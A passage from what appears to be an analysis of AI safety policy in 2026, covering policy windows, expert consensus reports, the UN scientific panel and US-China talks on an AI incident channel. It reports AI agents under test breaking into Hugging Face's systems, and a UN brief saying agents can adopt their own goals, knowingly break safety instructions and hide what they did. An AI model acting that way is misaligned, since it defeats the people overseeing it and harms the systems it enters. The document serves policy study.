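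David Sacks, a technology investor who advises the White House, had a less flattering explanation. He wrote that the companies faced huge product-liability claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack, and he suspected them of seeking rules that would burden smaller competitors. Berkowitz suggests that the companies may have wanted to avoid a crackdown whose terms they did not choose. These motives fit the account above, because in Kingdon's model people often join a coalition for their own reasons, and fear of a harsher law is an ordinary part of the politics stream.

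### Preparing a proposal or creating demand

A scientist or official with limited time has to choose between writing a proposal for the next crisis and trying to create demand for a proposal now. *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, by Whittlestone, an adviser at the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, described this choice before the incidents of 2026. She was responding to governments' loss of interest. At the Paris summit in early 2025, the US vice-president, JD Vance, had said he was not there to talk about AI safety.

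The reason to draft policies early is that nobody controls when a crisis comes, and officials who suddenly want a policy will take one that already exists. Whittlestone suggested drafting blueprints for regulation that was not politically possible at the time, and thought an AI incident might make it possible. Preparation also takes few resources, and one person can do it without being famous. But a draft can go out of date, especially in a field that changes as fast as AI. Amodei describes this problem with Anthropic's own safety policy. When the company set rigid requirements for future models, unimportant ones could take up nearly all the compliance work, while some of the largest risks were left out. A government can't revise a law as easily as a company can revise its policy.

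The case for creating demand is that a good draft achieves nothing if no minister asks for it. More information sometimes changes what voters and politicians care about, and politicians notice voters' concerns in an election year. Coxon had no detailed proposal, but he probably did more than any drafter to make members of Congress want one. Whittlestone warns, however, that this approach assumes people would care if they knew more, and some would not. People who issue warnings also lose credibility when the harm doesn't arrive on time. Warnings can also tie a cause to one party. Barack Obama urged Democrats that month to campaign on AI safety, and President Trump called the warnings a hoax.

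Whittlestone would do both, along with a third kind of work: proposals that reduce AI risk while serving a goal the government already has, such as preparing for cyberattacks. She adds that no one person or organisation could do all of this, so people with similar aims should divide the work. Who does what should depend on what each person can offer. Someone who can publicly give up something valuable, as Coxon did with his shares, can raise the alarm credibly. A civil servant usually can't campaign, but knows what form a proposal must take before a ministry will consider it. When a person could do either, the choice should depend on what is missing. In June 2026 a detailed draft already existed, so another would have added little. A year earlier, when few people had worked out how outsiders could check a company's training process, a technical proposal was probably more useful than another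 warning.

### Acting too early

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months. Many well-known scientists signed it, but the laboratories did not pause. Amodei said in September 2026 that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying those early models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

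He also thought that safety laws written in 2023 or 2024 would have targeted the wrong risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that only required companies to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, such as California's SB 53 in 2025. Disclosure was meant to produce the evidence for a stricter law later. An advocate who is too early for the main proposal can still ask for measures that would produce the evidence for it.

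Amodei partly concedes a weakness in this argument. If AI improves as fast as he says, evidence that convinces a legislature may arrive when little time remains, and he wrote in June that governments' first steps were at least a year behind. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in not pausing in 2023. Supporters of the open letter could add that it did some of what Kingdon calls softening up, since after three years of argument about a pause, a proposal merely to slow down sounded moderate.

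### Using the window for a weak text

When politicians want to be seen to act, they will often accept the first text that all parties can sign. The voluntary White House Accord came within three weeks of Amodei's September essay. If officials conclude that they have now dealt with AI safety, a stronger proposal has to wait for the next crisis. But Kingdon observed that a first success can make the next one easier, because it sets a precedent that supporters can build on. Amodei has treated the accord this way, welcoming it in November as a move towards embedded evaluators and immediately asking for legislation.

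Some critics think Amodei's own text is too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, objects that Amodei now says little about international coordination and seems to believe that a slowdown within the United States could make the risks very small. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes scenarios of AI development, expects that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and then negotiate with China.

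They disagree mainly about how long the safety research will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a domestic slowdown is a good use of the opportunity, but if Lifland is right, it would exhaust the available political support on a delay too short to matter.

### When a head of government shuts the window

President Trump answered the company heads the next day, at his golf resort in Ireland. He said the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He also said "we can put guardrails" but gave no details, according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). On Monday 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, then the chief executive of Nvidia, live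 on stage at a conference and called the warnings a hoax, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Johnson refused an emergency session of Congress, also because of China.

The refusal ended any chance of an official American slowdown that autumn, but other measures were still possible. On the Sunday that Trump dismissed the warnings, his chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, called Amodei's steps "actually pretty sensible" in an interview reported in The Business Times' *‘Whoever wins AI wins’*. He said that two other officials were studying the issue. Before the end of the month, the administration had agreed with China on a dialogue and an incident channel, and had reached its accord with the companies.

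Trump objected to losing the lead over China, and neither the incident channel nor the external evaluators threatened that lead. An entrepreneur who meets such a refusal should find out which part of the proposal caused it. Amodei's plan came in separable steps, so officials could take up the first without accepting the limits on speed. The essay may have had little to do with the deal with China, though. Xi Jinping's visit to Washington was already scheduled, and a summit creates its own opportunity for a deal because both leaders want something to announce.

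### Can anybody predict a window?

Like the labels for leaders, Kingdon's model can be fitted to events in hindsight. An analyst can say the window was open if governments act after a crisis, and that it was shut or somebody missed it if they don't. Several companies disclosed incidents in the summer of 2026, and in hindsight it is easy to pick the Hugging Face one as the turning point, even though Amodei himself says it hurt nobody and did little economic damage, and the company heads did not unite until roughly two months later.

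Three people's earlier statements can serve as rough tests. Whittlestone said that an AI incident could revive political interest. She was right about the kind of trigger, but gave no date and did not say what governments would do. Amodei said in June that policymakers were unusually open to action. If he meant that Congress would soon make testing compulsory, he was wrong, at least for that summer. Coxon came closest. In his resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translated into Turkish, he wrote that warning shots such as the Hugging Face attack had made pacing deals between American laboratories more feasible. He also wrote that he did not think the world was on course to prevent a global race. Four days later the American company heads agreed in public, while Trump and China stayed out. But Coxon had just left one of the companies and may have known what its managers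 were discussing.

A real prediction would name the proposal, the people who have to accept it and a date, and its author would publish it before the event. For example, a forecaster might have written in June 2026 that if an AI system broke into an outside company's network, at least two frontier developers would accept embedded evaluators within 90 days. Amodei and Altman accepted them on 12 September, so the forecast would have come true. The forecaster would also have to count the incidents that led to no action, because otherwise nobody could tell whether incidents make action more likely.

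An observer can test part of Kingdon's model before a crisis by checking whether a finished draft exists, whether the officials who must approve it have already rejected it, and which elections or summits are coming. Kingdon would expect a crisis to produce little when no draft exists or when the person with the final say is firmly opposed. These checks can't predict when an accident will happen, but on 14 September 2026 anyone could have used them to predict correctly that Trump would not agree to slow AI down that autumn.

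## Agreeing on a shared account of the science

Before officials can use a policy window, they have to agree on what the problem is. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, a minister who thought OpenAI had neglected ordinary computer security would have wanted stricter security rules, while one who thought companies were training agents they could not control would have wanted limits on training. Few ministers can judge such questions unaided, so they ask experts. The people who write the experts' answer can influence what governments later negotiate about.

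### Epistemic communities

In 1992 the American political scientist Peter Haas described the kind of expert network that governments turn to, which he called an epistemic community. He defined it by four things its members share. They share principled beliefs, which give them a reason to act, and causal beliefs about what produces a problem and what would reduce it. They use the same tests of validity to decide whether to accept a claim. They also share a policy enterprise, meaning practical work on the problem that they do because they expect it to make people better off.

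Most groups that advise governments lack at least one of the defining features of an epistemic community. Members of a trade association share a policy goal, but they would not drop it if the evidence contradicted their case, whereas Haas expected an epistemic community to withdraw from the debate if its causal beliefs were undermined. Physicists share causal beliefs and tests of validity, but as a profession they have no common policy goal.

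Haas thought these networks matter most when governments are uncertain. On a new and complicated issue, a government may not know what its choices will lead to, so it may not know which outcome would serve it best. Simple models of bargaining leave this out because they assume that each government knows what it wants. Experts who explain the causes can change what a government thinks its interests are. Their influence lasts longer if they get posts in ministries. Haas had seen this in the Mediterranean, where Algeria came to support pollution controls after ecologists gained positions in its government.

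AI safety researchers fit most of the definition. They want humans to keep control of AI, they believe that current training methods can give models goals nobody intended, and they work on testing and restraining models. Their tests of validity are weaker. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central result, though nine discussed their own limitations. This was a pilot in which one person coded the papers, but even the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share with independent checks was only about 28 per cent.

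### Litfin's objection

Karen Litfin, another American political scientist, argued in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that Haas gave scientists too much credit. Haas had presented the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, as an achievement of an epistemic community. Litfin replied that scientists still disagreed about how much ozone the world would lose. British researchers had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Nobody could yet explain it, and the negotiators agreed to leave it out of their calculations, but it still alarmed them.

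Litfin gave much of the credit to knowledge brokers, people who translate research for policymakers and choose how to frame it. Officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, moved the discussion from disputed forecasts of ozone loss to the amount of chlorine building up in the atmosphere, which was easier to calculate and supported deep cuts. Governments also welcomed or resisted the science partly according to what their chemical industries stood to gain or lose.

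Litfin's argument still leaves a role for the science. Chemists had shown in the 1970s that chlorine could destroy ozone, and without that result the officials would have had no evidence to frame. So Haas's claim holds in a narrower form. Experts can make some positions hard to defend and give negotiators something to measure, but the evidence is compatible with several policies, and whoever frames it affects which one governments choose. The people who set the scope of a report on AI and control its wording are therefore as important as the people who did the research.

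### How a consensus report comes about

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, is the best-known attempt to give governments a common account of AI risk. Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned the series as an evidence base for their decisions. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report makes no policy recommendations.

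The mandate left the writers room to choose their scope. The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks", those that arise from the most capable systems, while the 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. Bengio reasoned that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and that a narrower report would complement the work of the UN's new scientific panel. Both reasons are sensible, but narrowing the scope is also the kind of framing that Litfin described. A minister who reads only the newer edition will learn much more about cyberattacks and loss of control than about discrimination.

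The British government, as host of the Bletchley summit, chose Bengio to lead the work. A chair needs standing among scientists and has to be acceptable to rival governments. Bengio has a Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and works in Canada, outside the two leading AI powers. But he had signed the 2023 pause letter, so a sceptical official could call him an advocate. He tries to keep the roles apart. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview for the launch of the 2026 edition, he said, as a researcher and not as chair, that countries had a rational interest in an international agreement.

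For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, including China, India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom, nominated members of an Expert Advisory Panel, as did the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries). A separate team of more than 30 people under Bengio wrote the text. Outside specialists read the early drafts. The panel then commented on a combined draft, along with senior advisers and reviewers from civil society and from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

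Only the writing team could change the text. Government nominees gave only technical feedback, which the writers used where they thought it appropriate. Britain had a less visible kind of influence through its AI Security Institute, which supplied nine of the 14 members of the secretariat, the staff who organise the work. They did not decide the findings, but people who manage drafts and deadlines can affect which comments get attention.

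The writers also needed a rule about which evidence to accept. According to Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, they use their own judgment of a source's originality, its impact, and its openness about methods, limitations and opposing views, and do not require peer review. Requiring it would have excluded many company tests and recent papers, since peer review takes months. Without it, the writers may rely on results that nobody has independently checked, and Navaie's pilot suggests that there are many such results.

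Bommasani contrasts how the AI report and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) handle dissent. IPCC authors argue until they reach reasoned agreement rather than voting. If they fail, they use fixed terms for uncertainty ("likely", for instance, means a probability of at least 66 per cent), describe the competing interpretations and attach dissenting comments. The AI report has a general disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any contributor or any government. This protects the contributors, but readers cannot tell who objected to what. Bommasani, a member of the writing group, considers the report the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy, but says that it records existing agreement and does not create a consensus.

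The last decision is when to publish. Bengio's team released an interim version at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and the first full edition shortly before the Paris summit in early 2025. The office of the International AI Safety Report (2026) released the second edition on 3 February 2026, to inform the summit in New Delhi later that month. Good timing puts a report in front of ministers but doesn't guarantee their interest, as when Vance declined to talk about safety in Paris. AI also changes quickly between yearly reports, so the team published shorter updates in October and November 2025.

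### Who backed the report and what others took from it

Governments back the report by nominating an expert and sometimes publicising the result, which commits them to very little. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) names the country's panel member, Liming Zhu of the national research agency, and lists the Australian organisations that contributed, but the department does not adopt the findings as policy.

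The number of countries on the advisory panel also fell slightly. Bengio (2025) counted 30 in a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, and the February 2026 edition lists 29. The United States is not among the 29, although most of the companies the report describes are American.

Other scientific bodies have borrowed from the report. The organisers of the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research, described their first edition in 2025 as building on it. The UN's scientific panel adopted its idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those who wait for firm evidence may get it too late.

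The report's effect on agreements between governments is much harder to show. The topics that Bessent wanted to discuss with China in September 2026, such as uncontrollable agents, overlap with the risks in the report. But many other people, including staff at American AI companies, had given the same warnings, so the overlap does not show that his officials got the list from Bengio's team. The report contains no policy recommendations, so negotiators cannot copy a clause from it. Bengio told Transformer that he expected no treaty from the New Delhi summit and hoped for informal coordination instead.

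### The Singapore Consensus and the UN panel

| | International AI Safety Report | Singapore Consensus | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set it up | Governments at Bletchley, 2023 | Singapore, 2025 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Members | Over 100 experts, including nominees of 29 countries (2026 edition) | Over 100 contributors from 13 countries, including company staff (2026 edition) | 40 people from 37 countries, serving in a personal capacity |
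| Mandate | Evidence on general-purpose AI and its risks | Priorities for safety research | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| First output | Interim report, May 2024 | List of research priorities, May 2025 | Preliminary report, July 2026 |
| Role of governments | Nominees comment on drafts | Singapore organises the meeting; officials from several countries contribute | The General Assembly appoints members but cannot change findings |

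Singapore chose a question that competitors could agree on. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) argue that research on managing AI's risks is often in everyone's interest, because companies and countries can share much of it while giving up little competitive advantage. Staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic contributed to the 2026 edition, as did staff from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Chinese and Western scientists have also agreed on joint statements elsewhere, but usually with fewer company engineers taking part.

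The three parts of the 2025 edition covered assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. After a meeting in May 2026, the contributors added a fourth part on how society can withstand failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also published a companion report with ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and ensuring people can interrupt it. They describe the main document as a scientific consensus on research, not a policy document. Governments can use it to decide what to fund, but it contains no limits for them to propose to each other.

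The UN panel covers a much wider subject and has stricter membership rules. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) allows no more than two members to share a nationality or an employer, and requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The panel writes an annual report, which may inform policy but not prescribe it, and shorter briefs when it sees a need. It may not deal with military AI, so it can't advise on subjects such as the understanding between Trump and Xi about military decisions.

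The Secretary-General chose 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies had reviewed them, the Inquirer reported. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed them to the panel by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained because it believed the Russian member was too close to Russian state institutions. Two Americans joined the panel in their personal capacity despite their government's vote.

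The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March and held more than 60 online meetings and one three-day meeting in person. It published its preliminary report (2026) on 1 July, less than a week before the Global Dialogue in Geneva. The report covers AI's effects on health, jobs, human rights and the environment as well as safety. The members also listed subjects on which they could not yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on employment and how well existing AI rules work in practice.

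### Should governments approve the text?

The IPCC gives governments a much larger role. Its scientists write the full assessment, but government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line, in a meeting that usually lasts about a week. The scientists attend and can block any sentence that contradicts the full assessment. A government that has accepted every sentence can't easily dispute the science later, when it negotiates over emissions.

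Delegates sometimes use this power to remove inconvenient findings. In 2014 they deleted figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, because some governments feared that others would use the figures against them in the climate talks. Governments that approve a report may also decline to support it later. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on warming of 1.5°C. Two months later the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the report.

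The AI bodies have chosen independence, and speed is the best reason for it. The IPCC publishes a full assessment every five to seven years, while an AI finding can go out of date in months. Line-by-line approval would also let the United States or China delay any passage about its own companies. On 21 September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a brief about the break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. In the panel's press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN states that the panel's findings are not subject to its review or approval. An American delegate with a veto might well have stopped or weakened the brief.

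A drawback of independent reports is that no government has to accept findings it had no part in approving. As a compromise, scientists could keep control of the reports while governments approve only a few definitions and measurements shortly before negotiating a particular treaty. For example, governments could agree on what counts as a serious loss-of-control incident without having to endorse a 200-page assessment.

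### Wide agreement or sharp findings

A panel also has to decide how much agreement to require before publishing a finding. Maria Ressa, Bengio's co-chair, said the UN panel had been deliberately cautious in its July report and included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Even so, no member had to endorse every point. Wide agreement makes it harder for a government to dismiss a finding as one faction's opinion. But requiring it favours well-established results, and the evidence dilemma concerns dangers for which the evidence is still incomplete.

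The September brief was sharper because it dealt with one incident. The members concluded that three conditions for losing control had come together outside a laboratory: an agent with a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allowed it. They accepted the simpler explanation, that basic security practices had been overlooked, but considered another possibility more serious. They wrote that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

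The members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they said that uncertainty about one is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. Their account is more useful to a negotiator than a survey of every AI risk because it describes a specific failure that a rule could address. It also gave OpenAI and the US government something specific to dispute.

A panel can publish a broad report on a schedule and short briefs when something happens. A few mistaken or hasty briefs could damage the reputation the broad report depends on.

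### Is AI safety a narrow circle?

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues used Haas's term critically, describing AI safety as an epistemic community that grew out of effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) and the study of human extinction. They argued that its members reinforce one another's views through shared web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions, and mix moral convictions with claims to knowledge. If Ahmed and colleagues are right, a government that asks these experts for a neutral account of the science also gets their view of which dangers deserve attention.

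The contributor lists give the charge some support. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. Three of the committee's other 13 members (Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang) are senior advisers to the AI Safety Report, and two of the Singapore Consensus's three lead writers also worked on it. Because of this overlap, agreement between the Singapore and AI Safety reports is weaker evidence than a reader might suppose.

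One reply is that the overlap does not exclude people who disagree. Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser to the AI Safety Report, and Sayash Kapoor, one of its writers, are well known for arguing that AI is a normal technology and that fears of superintelligence are misplaced. The economist Daron Acemoglu, another adviser, has written mostly about jobs and inequality. Some overlap is hard to avoid because few people have worked closely with the most capable models. This reply would be stronger if the AI Safety Report showed which passages the sceptics had disputed.

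The UN panel is a better test of whether the worry about losing control of AI agents is limited to one group of scientists, because the Secretary-General chose its members through an open call. Only three of the 40 (Bengio, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf) are listed as chair or senior advisers of the AI Safety Report. The panel also warned about losing control of AI agents, which makes it less likely that only one group holds this worry. But the panel isn't fully independent of the earlier report, since Bengio co-chairs the panel and its members cite the report.

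Critics also disagree about the value of a broad membership. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) calls for experts from neglected disciplines and from more of the developing world, but warns that politicians can co-opt or blame supposedly independent scientists. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, doubts that even a diverse panel can be strictly scientific, because somebody still has to decide what counts as a risk or an opportunity. The American delegation worried that authoritarian governments would influence a body as broad as the UN's, and complained that the choice of members had not been transparent.

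Adding members can't satisfy all these critics, since a change that pleases one may alarm another. When the General Assembly appointed the UN panel, the British delegate asked its members to agree on rules for using evidence and handling differences of opinion, and then to publish them. With such rules, an outsider could at least see whether the panel had heard an objection and why it had rejected it.

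## Opening a channel between rival governments

The US government kept its distance from both the AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel, so neither gave American officials a regular place to talk about AI with their Chinese counterparts. When two governments barely discuss a subject, private citizens sometimes start talks that officials may later take over or draw on.

### How unofficial dialogue is meant to work

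An unofficial dialogue brings together well-connected people from rival countries who do not formally represent their governments. Joseph Montville, an American diplomat, called this Track II in the early 1980s to distinguish it from official diplomacy, or Track I. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues at the Geneva Graduate Institute, treats it as a way to build trust and a common vocabulary until governments are ready to make binding rules.

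The organiser first has to choose participants with enough standing at home that a minister will read their memos, and enough independence to say things a minister can't. A retired general or a professor who advises a ministry may be a better choice than a more famous scientist who knows no officials. In China a prominent academic usually works for a state university and may need permission to attend. Chinese participants are therefore less free to speak, but more likely to have someone in government to report to.

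Participants need to be able to speak without consequences. Many dialogues use the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This lets a Chinese engineer admit that a safety test went badly, or an American concede that an export control isn't working. But outsiders can't tell who objected to what, or whether anyone spoke with a government's quiet approval.

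Many meetings end with a joint text. Drafting it forces participants to find out whether they mean the same thing by phrases like "loss of control". A short text with one or two specific requests is more useful to officials than a long statement of concern, because they can copy a sentence from it into a negotiating brief.

Finally, someone has to take the text to officials who can act on it, and organisers have the least control over this step. In a survey by Ebner and colleagues, experts rated researchers and civil society groups as the most trustworthy participants in AI governance, but thought these groups lacked the power to shape its outcomes. The experts trusted companies least, although companies hold most of the technical knowledge.

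### The seismic stations of 1986

One of the best-documented successes of this kind involved nuclear testing. In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration opposed a complete ban on nuclear tests, arguing in part that the Soviet Union could cheat and would not allow monitoring on its territory. Mikhail Gorbachev had stopped Soviet tests in August 1985 and was asking the United States to do the same.

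In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the NRDC, and Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the academy who advised Gorbachev, were mainly responsible for it. Under the agreement, scientists from each country would run seismic stations, which record ground vibrations, near the other's main nuclear test site. By July American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan, which no American official had managed to arrange.

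The stations weakened the claim that Moscow would never accept foreign instruments near its test site. They also produced data on how well the rock in Kazakhstan carries seismic waves. The data mattered because Washington had accused Moscow of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit in a 1974 treaty, and estimates of an explosion's size depend on the rock. In 1988 the two governments themselves measured explosions at each other's test sites, and in 1990 they agreed on verification rules that let the 1974 treaty take effect.

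The arrangement did not change American policy on a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States attached conditions to visits by Soviet scientists and continued testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987. The Soviet military then made the Americans switch off their instruments during each test. The United States signed a comprehensive test ban treaty in 1996 but has not ratified it, and the treaty is still not in force.

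Gorbachev wanted to end the arms race before Cochran arrived, and Soviet negotiators accepted inspections of military exercises in other talks that September. The scientists may therefore only have sped up a change already under way. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who studied such networks in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), gives them more credit. He argues that outsiders found it hard to reach Soviet decision-makers, but that an idea that reached the top could quickly become policy. In the United States, outsiders had easier access but much more trouble turning their ideas into policy. Velikhov could speak to Gorbachev directly, while Cochran had no such contact in the White House.

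The NRDC agreement also gave both sides practical work. The scientists installed instruments and collected data that either government could use, whereas a joint statement in favour of a test ban would not have advanced the argument about cheating.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The closest AI equivalent is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the non-profit Safe AI Forum runs for Chinese and Western scientists. Participants include the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, as well as Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. They first met in England in 2023, then in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025.

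In Beijing they signed a list of red lines, things no AI system should be able to do. Gardels writes in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* that the list covers systems that copy or improve themselves without human involvement, seek power or deceive their creators. It also covers systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

The Venice statement turned the red lines into three requests to governments. States should create an international body of AI safety authorities to ensure that each country adopts minimum measures, such as registering models and setting tripwires. Developers should have to show their own government that a model will not cross a red line and, once its abilities pass an early-warning threshold, submit a "safety case", a detailed argument that the risk of harm is low. States and donors should also fund independent research on safety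 and on ways of checking other countries' claims, with a long-term target equal to a third of spending on AI research and development.

Gardels called this the first consensus of its kind between leading scientists from East and West. He co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the meeting, so he had a reason to be enthusiastic. He also compared the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, which brought Western and Soviet scientists together from 1957 and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Supporters credit Pugwash with helping to achieve the partial test ban of 1963 and later arms control treaties, but governments had their own reasons for wanting them.

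### Has any of the wording reached official texts?

To show that a phrase passed from scientists to governments, a researcher would want wording distinctive enough that the two groups are unlikely to have chosen it separately, a later official text that uses it, and a person who could have carried it from one group to the other. The evidence for the AI dialogues does not meet this standard.

At the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI should always remain under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that this closely matched what Bengio and others had told the UN Security Council a day earlier. But Xi was using standard Chinese wording that is older than the dialogues. A Chinese government expert committee used the phrase in its 2021 ethical norms for AI, and Beijing repeated it in its Global AI Governance Initiative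 of October 2023.

There is a stronger case that the red lines influenced governments. Two months after the Beijing meeting, ministers at the Seoul summit named deception and autonomous replication among the abilities that could let a model evade human oversight. China's current framework for developers covers some of the same behaviour. The timing fits, and Chinese signatories such as Yao have high standing at home (Xi wrote to him in June 2024 to praise his work). However, Western evaluators had been testing models for autonomous replication since 2023, so officials in either country could have picked up the term from technical papers or companies.

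The Venice statement also called for incident reporting, and two years later the United States and China agreed to report incidents to each other. But Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963, so an official who wanted something similar for AI would not have needed a scientist to suggest it. The dialogues probably helped less visibly, by giving senior Chinese scientists and their Western colleagues a list of dangers that both could describe to their governments in the same terms.

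### From Geneva to New York

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and never held a second round. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden was asking Xi to accept a rule the United States had adopted for its own weapons in 2022. Both governments included the affirmation in their accounts of the meeting, but neither said how anyone would verify compliance.

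During Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Bessent said that the two countries would set up a protocol for AI safety, and that they could talk because the United States was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Beijing confirmed within days that there would be a formal dialogue, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Nothing formal happened for the next four months, and in late July the press was still describing the first AI dialogue of Trump's second term as a plan.

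Over the summer, incidents involving models from both countries gave the two governments something to discuss. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) listed Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, alongside several American models that had acted outside the limits of a safety test. Ahead of the September summit, it still advised expecting little, because the two countries had different priorities and their recent talks had mostly produced frustration.

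Bessent met He Lifeng in New York on Sunday 20 September. The official Chinese account, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is almost entirely about trade and mentions AI in one sentence at the end. But China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue between the two countries, a description that excludes the Geneva talks. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

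The proposal still needed Trump's approval, and on Monday he had not decided, according to *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement* (Lawrence and Nitzberg, 2026). On Tuesday he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On Thursday, a few hours before he received Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is". The White House published the agreement late on Friday night.

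### What the September agreement contains

The White House fact sheet of 25 September listed two commitments on AI. The governments would hold a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The fact sheet gave no starting date for the channel. Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

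The two governments published separate texts. According to the American one, they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry told reporters who asked about the difference that it respected the American term, World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向* reported. This disagreement is harmless, but a similar one about the meaning of "incident" could stop a government from sending a warning.

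Chinese negotiators seem to have noticed the gap. A social media account run by China's state broadcaster quoted them as saying that time had been short in September and that three subjects were left for November. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题*, the two sides would first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if a government failed to report one. The third subject was a wider discussion that would include more countries' views.

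American specialists gave similar advice. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need rules that make its own companies report serious incidents, because it can't warn the other about incidents it doesn't know about. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other and assign technical staff. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

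Neither proposal requires a company to reveal how it builds its models. For the same reason, Ebner and colleagues found that incident reporting and a shared classification of risks were two of the three areas where near-term cooperation was most feasible.

### Shenzhen and an understanding nobody wrote down

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he also expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the public still did not know who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

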